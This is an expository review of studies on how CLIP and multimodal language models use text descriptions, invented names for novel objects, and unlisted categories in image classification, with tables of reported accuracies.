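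Menon and Vondrick kept the category name in each text because many features are relative to the category. For example, a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail".

With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, descriptions raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0% on ImageNet, from 43.8% to 48.9% on satellite images, and from 52.0% to 52.6% on bird species. Menon and Vondrick also argued that users can see why the method chose a category by looking up which descriptions matched best.

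Researchers tested whether CLIP could find pictures by description instead of name, using two things that became widely known only after OpenAI had trained it: the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle. They mixed a few pictures of each into ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and checked the ten best matches. With descriptions, CLIP found every picture of both. With names alone, it found no Wordle pictures and one of the Ever Given, which had its name written on the ship. The test was tiny, and the paper is unclear about its size. The text gives five pictures per category, but the score for finding one ship picture is 10%, which implies ten.

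This is the study's most direct evidence that a description can introduce a category. The descriptions worked because many people had already described both things online, so GPT-3 could too. CLIP had probably also seen ships and grids of letters in training. Nobody disputed what counted as the Ever Given. Even if a description let CLIP find pictures of Waismann's giant, it wouldn't settle whether the giant is a cat.

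### Random words in place of descriptions

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the content of the descriptions mattered. The researchers replaced the features GPT-3 had generated with random words such as "foot loud" and random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m", 30 per category, and averaged the scores as before. The table gives the average accuracy of the ViT-B/32 CLIP on eight test sets, including ImageNet and sets of bird and satellite images. Every text contains the category name.

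| What accompanies the name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| The category's own GPT-3 descriptions | 58.56% |
| One random selection of GPT-3 descriptions, the same for every category | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| The category's own descriptions with the words shuffled | 57.55% |
| Another category's descriptions | 55.03% |
| A broad type, such as "food" | 58.96% |

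Random text did as well as real descriptions on one version of CLIP. Real descriptions did slightly better on two others, scoring 69.14% against 68.95% on ViT-L/14 and 54.77% against 54.20% on a ResNet-50.

Much of the original gain also came from a weak baseline. Menon and Vondrick's CLIP scored 58.5% on ImageNet when given only category names, but Roth and colleagues got 62.0% from the same network by putting the usual phrase "A photo of a" before each name. With that phrase in the prompts both with and without descriptions, adding descriptions raised accuracy by 1.1 points instead of 4.5.

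Roth and colleagues attribute most of what remains to averaging. Each text vector reflects the category name and the words around it. Averaging many of these vectors cancels some of the variation and keeps the name, which they all share. *LLMs as Visual Explainers*, which favours descriptions, also says that averaging reduces noise in the name's vector. Adding random noise directly to the name's vector didn't help, so the variation has to pass through the text encoder.

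CLIP makes some use of descriptions, since giving each category the descriptions of another lowered accuracy below that for names alone. The loss was almost 10 points on satellite images but close to zero on pet breeds and bird species, where telling categories apart depends on the details that descriptions list. Roth and colleagues also scored each category by its best-matching description instead of the average over all its descriptions. Over 11 test sets, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% for names alone. The best match should have been informative if CLIP had been using the described features.

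Giving a category's broad type helped more than listing its features, mostly because the type clarified generic or ambiguous names, as "a type of pet" does for "boxer". Adding real descriptions to a mixture of random text and broad types raised the average from 59.47% to 60.21%. Real descriptions therefore help, but much less than the earlier results suggested.

### Removing the name

Roth's control always includes the category name, so it can't show what CLIP does with a description alone. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (Qu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) removes the name. It uses three standard collections of labelled photographs: AWA2 (50 kinds of animal), CUB (200 bird species) and FLO (102 kinds of flower). Each category has a document of up to several hundred words from A-Z Animals, All About Birds or Wikipedia, and ChatGPT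 supplied extra text for the 154 categories with thin entries. The giraffe's document describes its neck, its markings, its small horns and the savannah where it lives.

In the test with names, CLIP received "A photo of a", the name and the document. In the test without names, "animal", "bird" or "flower" replaced the name.

Qu and colleagues compared CLIP with their own model, EmDepart, which they trained to match photographs with documents. EmDepart represents each photograph and each document by four or five vectors, which can specialise in features such as shape, colour or habitat. It counts only the best-matching pairs of vectors, because a photograph may not show everything its document describes, as when a close-up of a giraffe's head leaves out the savannah. The researchers trained EmDepart on labelled photographs of some categories and also tested it on categories it had not seen.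 The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model and text | AWA2 | CUB | FLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, name only | 92.0 | 54.1 | 66.8 |
| CLIP, name and document | 92.2 | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| CLIP, document without name | 47.2 | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| EmDepart, standard test | 84.8 | 51.9 | 67.3 |
| EmDepart, without name | 68.5 | 43.2 | 56.4 |

Documents raised CLIP's accuracy by at most 4.2 points when the name was present, while removing the name lowered it by 43 to 53 points. Even without the name, CLIP did much better than guessing, which would get about 2% on AWA2, 0.5% on CUB and 1% on FLO if it chose among all the categories.

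EmDepart's scores fell much less, but the table mixes two measures. CLIP's scores are accuracies averaged over categories. EmDepart's scores on the standard test match figures that the paper reports elsewhere as harmonic means, a kind of average, of its accuracy on categories it trained on and on new ones. Its 67.3% for flowers, for example, combines 94.4% on familiar categories with 52.3% on new ones. The scores without names probably combine both as well, so they don't show how well EmDepart recognises a new flower from a document alone.

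Qu and colleagues also don't say how they fitted documents of hundreds of words into CLIP's text encoder, which takes much shorter texts. The sample documents they print use the category's name repeatedly, and they don't say whether they deleted it there too. If they left some names in, removing them all would lower CLIP's scores further.

Shorter descriptions give the same result. *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed the names from Menon and Vondrick's method, and the method's accuracy on CUB fell from 53.78% to 5.89%. With the names in place, giving each bird another species' descriptions lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Without names, wrong descriptions scored 0.59%, close to guessing, so the right ones added about five points. With scientific names, which are rare in web captions, in place of common ones, CLIP scored 5.95% from the names alone and 7.66% with descriptions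 added, so the descriptions helped little with unfamiliar names.

Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, report averages of 78.24% with names alone and 24.31% with descriptions alone, over three datasets and three versions of CLIP. A wrong name lowered CLIP's similarity score by 5.91 on average, while a wrong feature, as in "a bird with blue wheels", lowered it by 0.23. The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100, the largest scale that CLIP's probability formula allows. If so, the right name makes a category exp(5.91), or about 370, times as probable as a wrong name does, while the right feature makes it only exp(0.23), or about 1.26, times as probable as a wrong feature does. On flowers, the wrong features scored slightly higher than the right ones.

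### Whether the text encoder is to blame

These failures don't prove that descriptions lack the necessary information, because CLIP's text encoder may be poor at extracting it. The results would then reflect a limit of one kind of network, not of language. Pham and colleagues say that the encoder may miss details specific to birds, handles "and", "or" and negation badly, and has trouble linking each property to the thing it describes. For example, it may produce nearly the same vector for "a bird with a red head and blue wings" as for "a bird with a blue head and red wings".

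Pham and colleagues' classifier, PEEB, suggests that the encoder is only part of the problem. They kept CLIP's text encoder fixed and changed how the classifier compares text with pictures. GPT-4 describes 12 body parts of each species, such as the throat and the wings. PEEB finds those parts in the photograph, compares each with its description, and adds up the 12 similarities, without using species names. It scored 64.33% on CUB, compared with 52.02% for CLIP with species names, and fell to 0.88% when the researchers scrambled the descriptions. The text vectors must therefore carry a good deal of information about birds, which CLIP fails to use when it compares a whole description with a whole picture.

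But PEEB needed a lot of training on birds to do this. It learned from about 290,000 photographs of nearly 11,000 species, which for the 64.33% result included other photographs of the test species. When Pham and colleagues excluded all CUB species from this pretraining and then fine-tuned the model on some of them, it scored 80.78% on those species and 41.74% on the ones it had never seen. On a harder split, in which the new species were less like the familiar ones, it scored 20.31%.

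EmDepart supports the same reading. Its text component combines GloVe, a set of word vectors published in 2014, with two small network layers, so it is not an especially powerful language model. But like PEEB, it learned from pictures paired with descriptions instead of web captions. A text encoder's training data may matter more here than its size.

The descriptions themselves are also unreliable. When Pham and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions of 20 bird species by hand, an average of 45% didn't match the bird's features. Correcting some of them raised accuracy on the affected species by about 10 points. In Menon and Vondrick's study, GPT-3 misread a category name and described "Vespa", the scooter, as a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian.

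Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* that descriptions do help if they are selected well. For example, "feathers" can't separate parrots from sparrows because both have them. Their method first has CLIP use category names to shortlist three categories for a picture, then uses labelled sample pictures to select the descriptions that best separate those three. When they scored categories by descriptions alone, accuracy with the language model's own choices was 11.65% on ImageNet and 3.47% on CUB, compared with 50.10% and 41.53% with the selected descriptions.

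The comparison favours the selected descriptions, because the shortlist already contains most of the information in the names. Choosing among three candidates is much easier than choosing among 1,000. Random descriptions scored 0.08% on ImageNet, about what guessing among all 1,000 categories would give, so the unselected descriptions seem to have been tested on the full list. Ma and colleagues ran a fairer test that used each name once and added five selected descriptions that didn't contain it. This scored 53.80% on CUB, compared with 51.79% for the language model's own descriptions. The two-point gain can't come from repeating the name, so it is evidence that CLIP can use some descriptions. But selecting them requires labelled pictures of every category, which nobody would have for the new beetle.

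### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models process text much better than CLIP and might do far better with descriptions. The closest test on birds used GPT-4V, a multimodal model from 2023. Pham and colleagues gave it PEEB's part descriptions for all 200 CUB species and asked it to choose one for each photograph. It scored 69.40%, but the prompt included the species names, so GPT-4V could have recognised many of the birds without using the descriptions.

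Two 2026 studies also leave open whether a model can identify a category from its description alone. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* scores every answer against class names. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* replaces the names with labels such as "Class 1", but it defines each class by example pictures, not by text. The figures above for CLIP are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

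Even with the names hidden, a good language model could work out from a description of a red bird with a crest and a black mask that it means a northern cardinal, and then look for a cardinal. A high score would show that the model can recover a name it already knows. To test whether a description can introduce a new category, researchers need objects that have no name.

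## New objects with invented names

Psychologists study word learning by giving an unfamiliar object an invented name, such as "dax", and asking which other objects are daxes. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out in 1960 that, in theory, a word spoken in front of an object could mean infinitely many things. In practice, people make similar guesses. They tend to extend a new noun to things of the same shape and ignore colour and texture, a habit called the shape bias.

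*Would you still call this Dax?*, by Ada Defne Tür and colleagues, tests multimodal language models and people on invented objects with invented names, so the models have no earlier uses of the words to rely on. Older tests often used real words. For example, *World-to-Words*, by Ma, Pan and Chai (2023), kept 31 English words out of the captioned pictures a model was trained on, but the model's language component may already have been trained on text containing them.

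### Ninety objects

Tür and colleagues built the Novel Visual References Dataset, which has 19,176 pictures of 90 objects. Thirty of the objects are familiar, such as a chair, a wallet and a golden retriever. Another 30 combine known things, as in a cross between a boar and a toaster, or a lion covered in feathers. The last 30 are fully novel. The researchers wrote specifications for them from lists of outlines, materials, structures, surfaces and colours, then generated the pictures with Gemini 3 Pro Image. One has a domed cap of coral-coloured ceramic on splayed legs, pitted on top and glossy underneath.

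The researchers gave every object an invented name, even familiar ones such as the chair, which they called a "blomwich". The familiar objects test whether a model will accept a new word for something it can already name. GPT-4o suggested the names, and the researchers kept those that models split into exactly three tokens.

### One dog, eleven alterations

The researchers altered each object in 11 ways, each in up to 20 steps. For the golden retriever, they used simple code to add noise, shrink the picture, pixelate it, compress it or shift its colours. Image generators helped with the other six alterations, which were giving the dog a new texture such as slime, putting it in front of an unsuitable background, drawing it more and more crudely, deforming its shape, adding parts and removing parts.

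In most series each step starts from the previous picture, so the changes add up. When the generator removes parts, the dog loses its legs, ears, nose, eyes and tail, and finally its torso. These series lasted about 16 steps on average before nothing was left to remove. In the drawing series, the dog is a polished illustration at step 3, a few rough overlapping shapes at step 10 and a single blob of paint at step 15. Step 20 is a blank white image, so rejecting the word there only means that nothing is visible. The middle steps of the part and shape series are more informative, because the object is still visible and people can reasonably wonder whether the word applies.

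Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model, checked the edits automatically, but the researchers found faults in 18 of the 100 pairs of neighbouring steps they inspected. In some, the generator had removed one part and added another. If 18% is typical and the faults are independent, the chance of ten steps in a row without a fault is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%, so a dog at step 10 of part removal has probably changed in some unintended way too. This makes comparisons between kinds of alteration less reliable, but it matters less for comparisons between people and models, since both saw the same pictures.

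### Three ways to question a model

The researchers tested three open models, Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B and Molmo2 8B, and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None is among the strongest models of 2026, and Qwen2-VL, Idefics3 and GPT-4o mini date from 2024.

In the naming test, the model sees the original dog with its invented name in the caption, among four similar-looking pictures with ordinary one-word captions. It then sees the altered dog and completes the caption "This image is best described by the reference:". It can answer with the invented word, with "dog" or with anything else.

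The naming test shows only the model's first choice. If that choice is "dog" at every step, the test can't show whether the invented word is becoming less likely. For the open models, the researchers therefore also measured how probable the invented word was as the caption:

score = (1/N)·Σ log P(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1), C)

N is the number of tokens in the word, t_i is its i-th token, and C is everything in the prompt. A higher score means the model is closer to using the word.

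In the third test, the model sees the original picture with the text "Let's call the object in this image" followed by the invented word. It then sees the altered picture and rates how strongly it agrees that both images could be called by that word, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

People did only the rating test. Thirty native English speakers each rated 80 pairs of pictures, which gave three ratings for each of 800 pairs. The pairs covered seven kinds of alteration at eight steps each, so each combination has about 14 pairs and 43 ratings. The averages of three ratings were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.80 out of 1. But participants took an average of six minutes and 47 seconds for the whole task, about five seconds per pair, so the ratings are quick impressions.

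### New words for familiar and unfamiliar objects

All five models used the invented word least for familiar objects and most for fully novel ones, with the composed objects in between. GPT-4o mini preferred ordinary names particularly strongly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used the invented words most. Tür and colleagues compare this pattern to mutual exclusivity, children's tendency to assume that each thing has only one name, so a new word must refer to something unfamiliar.

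It's not clear that the models did anything wrong. People weren't given a naming test, and an adult who had just seen a chair captioned "blomwich" might well write "chair" under the next one. Qwen2-VL used the invented words 6–10% more when the four other pictures in the prompt were random or similar only in colour than when they were similar in appearance.

Models that had picked up a word mostly kept using it as the object changed, though less often. The probability scores fell in all three open models, most steeply for Qwen2-VL when parts were missing. For familiar objects, the scores were low and flat.

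### Where people stop using the word

In the rating test, models and people ranked the alterations in the same order. Adding or removing parts lowered ratings most, followed by deforming the shape and then drawing the object more crudely. Changing the colour or background had little effect, except that Molmo2 gave low ratings when the colour changed. So the models show something like the human shape bias, even for objects that didn't exist before the study.

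The researchers measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the ratings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of cases and d is the difference between a case's two ranks. Suppose people rate a recoloured dog 7, a deformed dog 4 and a legless dog 2, and a model rates them 7, 6 and 5. The order is the same, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1, although the model rates the legless dog three points higher than people do. If the model had rated them 7, 5 and 6, the last two dogs would swap ranks, giving d values of 1 and −1, and ρ would be 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

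The table gives the correlation between each model's average ratings and people's across the 56 combinations of alteration and step. It also shows how well each model's answers in the naming test agree with its own ratings.

| Model | Ratings and people's ratings | Ratings and the model's own naming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.915 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.905 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.812 | 0.45 |
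| Molmo2 8B | 0.771 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3 8B | 0.742 | 0.36 |

Gemini's score may be inflated, because the same model had helped to remove steps that didn't look more altered than the ones before. But GPT-4o mini, which had no part in this, matched people slightly better than Gemini did. It was also the least consistent model. It often accepted an invented word when asked about it but didn't use the word itself.

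Despite the high ρ, the models' ratings differed greatly in level from people's. By step 10 of part removal and shape deformation, people's ratings averaged below 3, meaning they somewhat disagreed that the word still applied, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. Models gave ratings of 1 or 2 to objects that had lost nearly all their parts, so they eventually stop applying the word, but later than people. Linguists call it over-extension when a learner applies a word more widely than other speakers do, as when a toddler calls every four-legged animal a dog.

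### Agreeing with almost anything

High ratings might come from a broad idea of what the word covers or from a habit of agreeing. Tür and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of pictures that showed entirely different objects. The model most often answered 3, "somewhat disagree", but in 30% of cases it answered 6, "agree". By contrast, all 30 participants in the human study answered 1 or 2 for each of the five pairs of unrelated pictures they saw as attention checks.

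Qwen2-VL therefore over-extends new words partly because it tends to say yes. Most of the 6s came when the second picture showed a fully novel object. Qwen2-VL seems to accept a new word for anything that has no name of its own, even if it looks nothing like the object that first received the word. The researchers didn't run this control on the other four models, so we don't know how much of their gap with people has the same cause.

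The wording of the question may also raise the ratings. A literal-minded reader could say that both pictures *could* be called anything. The word also follows "Let's call the object in this image" without "a" or "the", so it might be a name for one individual, like "Rex", instead of a kind of thing. A name like that would still apply after the individual lost a leg. However, people who read the same question still rejected the word.

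### Do people assume a hidden nature?

By the last step, people rated altered novel objects about two points lower on average than altered familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same.

Tür and colleagues suggest that this fits psychological essentialism, a theory they cite from the psychologists Susan Gelman and Frank Keil. It holds that people assume the members of an established category share a hidden nature that surface changes can't remove. People therefore think a dog without ears or a tail is still a dog because it is still a dog inside. The theory can be true of people even if dogs have no such nature. The researchers interpret their results as showing that models mostly go by how similar two pictures look. They added this argument after the paper's first version, from June 2026. They present it as consistent with their results, but they did not design the experiment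 to test it.

Their data support it only partly. The image generators had the most trouble altering familiar objects, which the researchers think is because the generators tend to preserve objects from their training data. A dog at step 10 may therefore have changed less than a novel object at step 10, which alone could explain why people rated the dog higher. But a model that relied on visual similarity should then have rated the dog higher too, and the models didn't. So either the familiar objects changed about as much as the novel ones, or the models weren't following visual similarity very closely.

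The researchers used CLIP's image vectors to measure how similar each altered picture was to the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating rose from 40% to 90% as the cosine similarity rose from 0.6 to 1.0, but Molmo2's rose by only 2%. Similarity, at least as CLIP measures it, explains a lot about Gemini's ratings and almost nothing about Molmo2's. It also can't explain why Qwen2-VL gave high ratings to unrelated objects. The abstract in the project's code repository attributes the models' behaviour to "overreliance on surface features", which is hard to reconcile with how little most changes of colour affected them.

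Essentialism predicts that people will keep using the same name for an altered living thing more readily than for an altered artefact, since an artefact such as a wallet has no obvious inner nature. Of the 30 familiar objects, 20 are animals (counting "bat" as the animal) and 10 are artefacts. The paper doesn't compare the two groups, but its repository includes the participants' ratings needed to do so. Essentialism also suggests that missing legs should make little difference to whether people call an animal a dog. People's ratings fell most steeply for changes to parts, although those averages mix familiar and novel objects.

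A simpler explanation would also account for the two-point gap. People know a lot about how dogs vary because they have seen large and small ones, and perhaps one with three legs. They have seen only one example of the coral-capped object, so they can't tell whether its legs matter. They can also silently read the dog's invented name as "golden retriever" and rely on years of using that term.

An invented name for a new object has no history beyond the act of naming, so it has open texture from the start, and nothing settles whether a version with two extra legs still counts. When the models apply the name to that version, they depart from the average judgment of 30 people, but they don't break any rule for using the name. The averages also don't show how much the people agreed, since three ratings per pair are too few to tell a shared rejection from a split.

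### Models that extend a word too little

In other experiments, some models extended new names too narrowly. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, photographed ten simple solids in four colours and tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model. In one test, the model saw three objects of the same shape and colour, such as three red cubes, under a nonsense name, and had to say whether the name also applied to an object that matched them only in shape or only in colour. When the researchers described the objects in words instead of showing photographs, GPT-4o and Claude did not extend the name to any of these partial matches.

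Unlike Tür's tests, these use a separate new object instead of an altered version of the first one, require a yes-or-no answer instead of a rating, and involve different models. How far a model extends a new word therefore seems to depend a good deal on how people ask, and Tür's results from five models are not enough to conclude that models over-extend in general.

In another of Allen's tests, a green cube was called a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the models had to name a yellow cube. Overall, they tended to go by shape, more so with photographs than with descriptions. When a description mentioned colour before shape, they were more likely to go by colour. Someone who introduces a category in words may therefore unintentionally shift its boundary by mentioning one feature before another. The effects varied between models and tasks, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

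### Learning how far to extend a word

Training can change how a system extends new words. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020), an agent in a simulated room looked at three objects, received a message such as "This is a dax" for each, and then had to pick up the one that an instruction named. When the room contained the same objects, a well-trained agent almost always succeeded. When each object was replaced with a different example of its category, the agent was right about 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Training it on episodes that required this kind of extension raised its accuracy on new categories to 88%.

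The agent learned to extend words according to the categories of ShapeNet, the collection of 3D models that supplied the objects. People had already decided which models were cups and which were vases, so the agent could be right or wrong. In Tür's study, nobody had categorized the novel objects beforehand.

It is less clear whether text alone can teach this skill. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) trained small language models (3.4 to 25.6 million parameters) on artificial text in which shape always defined the category. They scored 50–52% on new nouns, no better than chance. By contrast, in a study that the paper cites, 17-month-olds who learned names for shape-defined categories went on to group entirely new objects by shape. Multimodal language models are far larger and also train on pictures, so this result is limited as direct evidence about them, but it suggests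 that their shape bias doesn't follow automatically from seeing many shape-based nouns.

CLIP can't learn a new word from one remark in a prompt. Its text encoder turns an invented name such as "dax" into a vector, but nothing connects that vector with the right pictures. Researchers therefore train a new vector for the name on a few labelled photographs. In *Seeing Before Naming* (Adineera and Kim, 2026), training on one photograph per category gave 72.7% accuracy on landmarks, and training on 16 gave 96.7%. On insects and spiders, the same increase raised accuracy from 33.8% to only 45.4%. Adineera and Kim warn that "novel" in their paper means new to the task, and that they didn't check whether the model's pretraining data included the categories.

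These scores show whether CLIP can choose the right name from a list. They can't measure over-extension, because every test picture belongs to one of the listed categories.

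## Objects missing from the list of names

In tests of how well CLIP learns new names, every picture shows something on the list of names, but in other uses a picture may show something else. If someone sorts photographs with a list of pet breeds and one shows a fox, CLIP will label it as a breed of dog or cat. The word "fox" probably appeared in many of the captions CLIP was trained on, but it isn't on the user's list.

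Multimodal language models can answer without a list. Someone must then decide whether "animal", "fox" or "red fox" counts as the right answer.

### Why CLIP always picks a name

CLIP's percentages add up to 100% across the names on the list, so some name always scores highest and no percentage is left for "none of these". A user could add that phrase to the list, but the text encoder would treat it as one more name.

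Some systems already try something similar. ViLD, an object detector that learned from CLIP, includes the word "background" in its list of names to catch everything else. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, 2024) removed the names of all the labelled objects from the list and ran ViLD on photographs. It still returned 300 false detections per photograph, although that count includes detections of very low confidence.

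Researchers call spotting such objects open-set recognition. From 2013, they defined an unknown object as one whose category was missing from the training data. Miller and colleagues argue that this definition no longer works for models trained on most of the things people photograph. They instead count an object as unknown if its name is missing from the query set, so whether a fox is unknown depends on which names the user lists.

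### Taking away the right name

Miller and colleagues tested six CLIP-style models from 2021 to 2023 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Each model classified every photograph twice, first with all 1,000 names and then with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second round was wrong. The researchers examined whether a model's confidence separated these 50,000 wrong answers from its correct answers in the first round.

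A user can set a confidence threshold and accept only answers above it. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the user accepts. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. The table shows both measures, in percent, at a low and a high threshold. The column for accepting everything is calculated from the researchers' counts.

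| Model | Accuracy with all names | Precision, accepting everything | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 | 38.3 | 46.2 | 3.4 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 39.5 | 48.1 | 8.3 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 38.8 | 46.0 | 3.4 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 5.0 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | 43.1 | 52.1 | 2.2 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 10.5 |

CLIP got 31,023 photographs right in the first round. To keep 95% of those answers, about 29,500, the user must also accept about 34,300 false names, or 69% of all the false names CLIP gave. To bring false names down to 5% of the accepted answers, the user can keep only about 1,050 of the right ones.

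Precision depends on how often the object's name is missing from the list. Here there is one photograph with the name missing for every photograph with it listed. If there were a tenth as many with the name missing, the same low threshold would give CLIP a precision of about 90%, but it would still let through 69% of the false names.

Some of the "false" names may also be correct, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects on the list. If a photograph labeled "sunglasses" shows a man wearing sunglasses and a T-shirt, then "T-shirt" is a fair answer once "sunglasses" is removed.

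CLIP's top percentage was a better warning sign of a false answer than its raw top cosine, even though the percentage doesn't measure how well a name fits in absolute terms. When a right answer and a false one are picked at random, the top percentage is higher for the right answer about 80% of the time, and the top cosine only 72% of the time.

Luo and colleagues nevertheless built their benchmark of unusual concepts on raw cosines, with a separate threshold for each model. They took 2,000 ordinary pictures, such as handwritten digits and pets, and found each picture's highest cosine with any of 553 concept phrases. They set the threshold so that about 5% of these pictures exceeded it. They counted a concept as recognised if the picture's cosine with the right phrase was above the threshold. No model recognised more than 79.8% of the full set. Using a threshold removes the forced choice,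 but Luo and colleagues checked only the right phrase for each picture, so a model could pass while also accepting several wrong ones.

### Longer lists and meaningless names

Listing every noun in the dictionary could supply the missing names, but each added name is also another wrong answer a model can choose. Miller and colleagues tried a version of this by adding names from WordNet to ImageNet's 1,000. As the list grew, the models classified the original photographs less accurately and got worse at separating right answers from false names. Near-synonyms can't explain much of this decline, because the added names were related to the existing categories but weren't close relatives of them.

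The team also tried adding decoys, which were either random strings such as "braxl" or random vectors with the same average and spread as the real names' vectors. The model rejected a picture as unknown if its closest match was a decoy.

With 2,500 random strings as decoys, CLIP's false names fell from 50,000 to 35,092, but its accuracy with the full list fell from 62.1% to 57.3%. Its precision at 95% recall rose only from 46.2% to 49.8%, because the decoys mostly caught errors that already had low confidence. ImageBind's precision rose more, from 52.8% to 66.1%, and its false names fell to 22,872, but its accuracy fell by 8.4 points. With 2,500 random vectors, SigLIP's false names fell to 2,258, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%.

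Some strings work much better than others. "Awy" was especially good at catching unknown objects for ImageBind, and the paper lists the reason as an open question.

More accurate models did better overall at telling right answers from false names, but that may not hold for the hardest cases. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studied objects that closely resemble a listed category, such as a bird species missing from a list of similar species. Classifiers often accepted these objects as members of a listed category with high confidence, and stronger image encoders could make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues reduced it by checking whether a picture provides enough evidence for the particular category predicted, instead of applying one threshold to all categories.

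### Answering without a list

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the closed-list prompt contains all 1,000 ImageNet names and tells the model to return one of them for the main object. The free-answer prompt has no list. It asks for the most specific label that fits and gives examples such as "blue morpho butterfly".

The researchers match each free answer to the ImageNet name with the nearest text vector. When a model is asked to choose from a list but answers with something that isn't on it, they match that answer the same way, though strict scoring would count it as wrong.

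The table covers 31,250 photographs from 625 categories, with answers scored against ImageNet's original labels. The last two columns show how often a model answered with something not on the list, even though the prompt said not to. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Free answer | List | List, stray answers mapped | Strayed, all pictures | Strayed, no listed name fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
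| LLaVA-OV | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 26.8 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 5.3 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Straying from the list explains only part of LLaVA-OV's lower accuracy, since even after mapping the model scored nine points lower with the list than without it. The study doesn't test what caused the remaining gap, but it may be the length of a prompt with 1,000 names, because LLaVA-OV seems to handle long inputs badly. On a sample of 625 photographs, its accuracy fell from 42.6% to 27.2% when the researchers sent ten pictures at a time instead of one.

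GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 mostly kept to the list and did better with it. They probably learn from the list which words the test uses and how specific to be. Without it, a model can give a true answer that maps to the wrong name.

The choice of text encoder also affects the free-answer scores. Qwen3-VL scored from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on the encoder and on whether phrases like "a photo of a" surrounded the names. The study reports the best encoder for each model. Earlier researchers had instead looked for the class name inside the answer, and concluded that free answering always did worse than choosing from a list.

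### Where the list comes back

The mapping step has the same flaw as CLIP, because it always picks the nearest name on the list, even when none fits. GPT-4o called one bird a seagull, which isn't an ImageNet category, and the researchers' corrected label is albatross. They present this as a case where a fixed list forced a label on something outside it, but their annotators were also working from a list.

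Free answering solves the problem for someone who reads "seagull" under a photograph, because that reader doesn't need the mapping. Anyone who wants to count birds or compare two models still needs the list for scoring.

Shorter lists of names make the task look easier than it is. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o chose the original label 99.6% of the time from four options when the other three were random, 90.7% when the other three were easily confused categories, and 74.7% with all 1,000 names.

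The wording of the options also matters. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) asked models to match birds with one of four descriptions that didn't name the species. GPT-4o scored 71.2% when all four descriptions were long, 45.2% when only the right one was short, and 92.8% when only the right one was long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.3%, 54.5% and 80.0% in the same three conditions. So adding detail to a wrong option can make a model more likely to choose it.

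### Right but too general

"Animal", "dog" and "beagle" can all describe the same photograph. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found in 1976 that people usually choose the middle one, which the researchers called the basic level. Experts tend to choose narrower names in their own field.

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) asked two open models to describe 28,250 pictures "in minimal words" and checked whether each answer contained the basic-level word. Llama 3.2 Vision used it 60% of the time and Molmo 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, the figures fell to 54% and 49%.

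The researchers conclude that the models share the human preference, but the method is crude. Any answer without the exact word counts as broader or narrower, even if it is a synonym or a mistake. The expert prompt also made the models state their profession first, and the researchers cut every answer off at 30 tokens, so some may have ended before the word appeared.

*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) grades free answers in more detail. A language model compares each answer with the correct label and gives it one of six grades. If the label is "golden-winged warbler", the answer "warbler" is graded slightly too broad and "bird" is graded generic. The other grades are exact, narrower than the label, declined and wrong.

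The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers in each grade, with exact and narrower answers combined. "Trained" is the same model after the researchers' training method, and "best of 64" takes the highest-graded of 64 attempts at each picture.

| Pictures | Version | Exact or narrower | Slightly broad | Generic | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, food, pets | Original | 39.5 | 4.3 | 39.4 | 1.4 | 15.4 |
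| | Told to be specific | 51.2 | 6.2 | 22.4 | 3.4 | 16.8 |
| | Trained | 69.0 | 5.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
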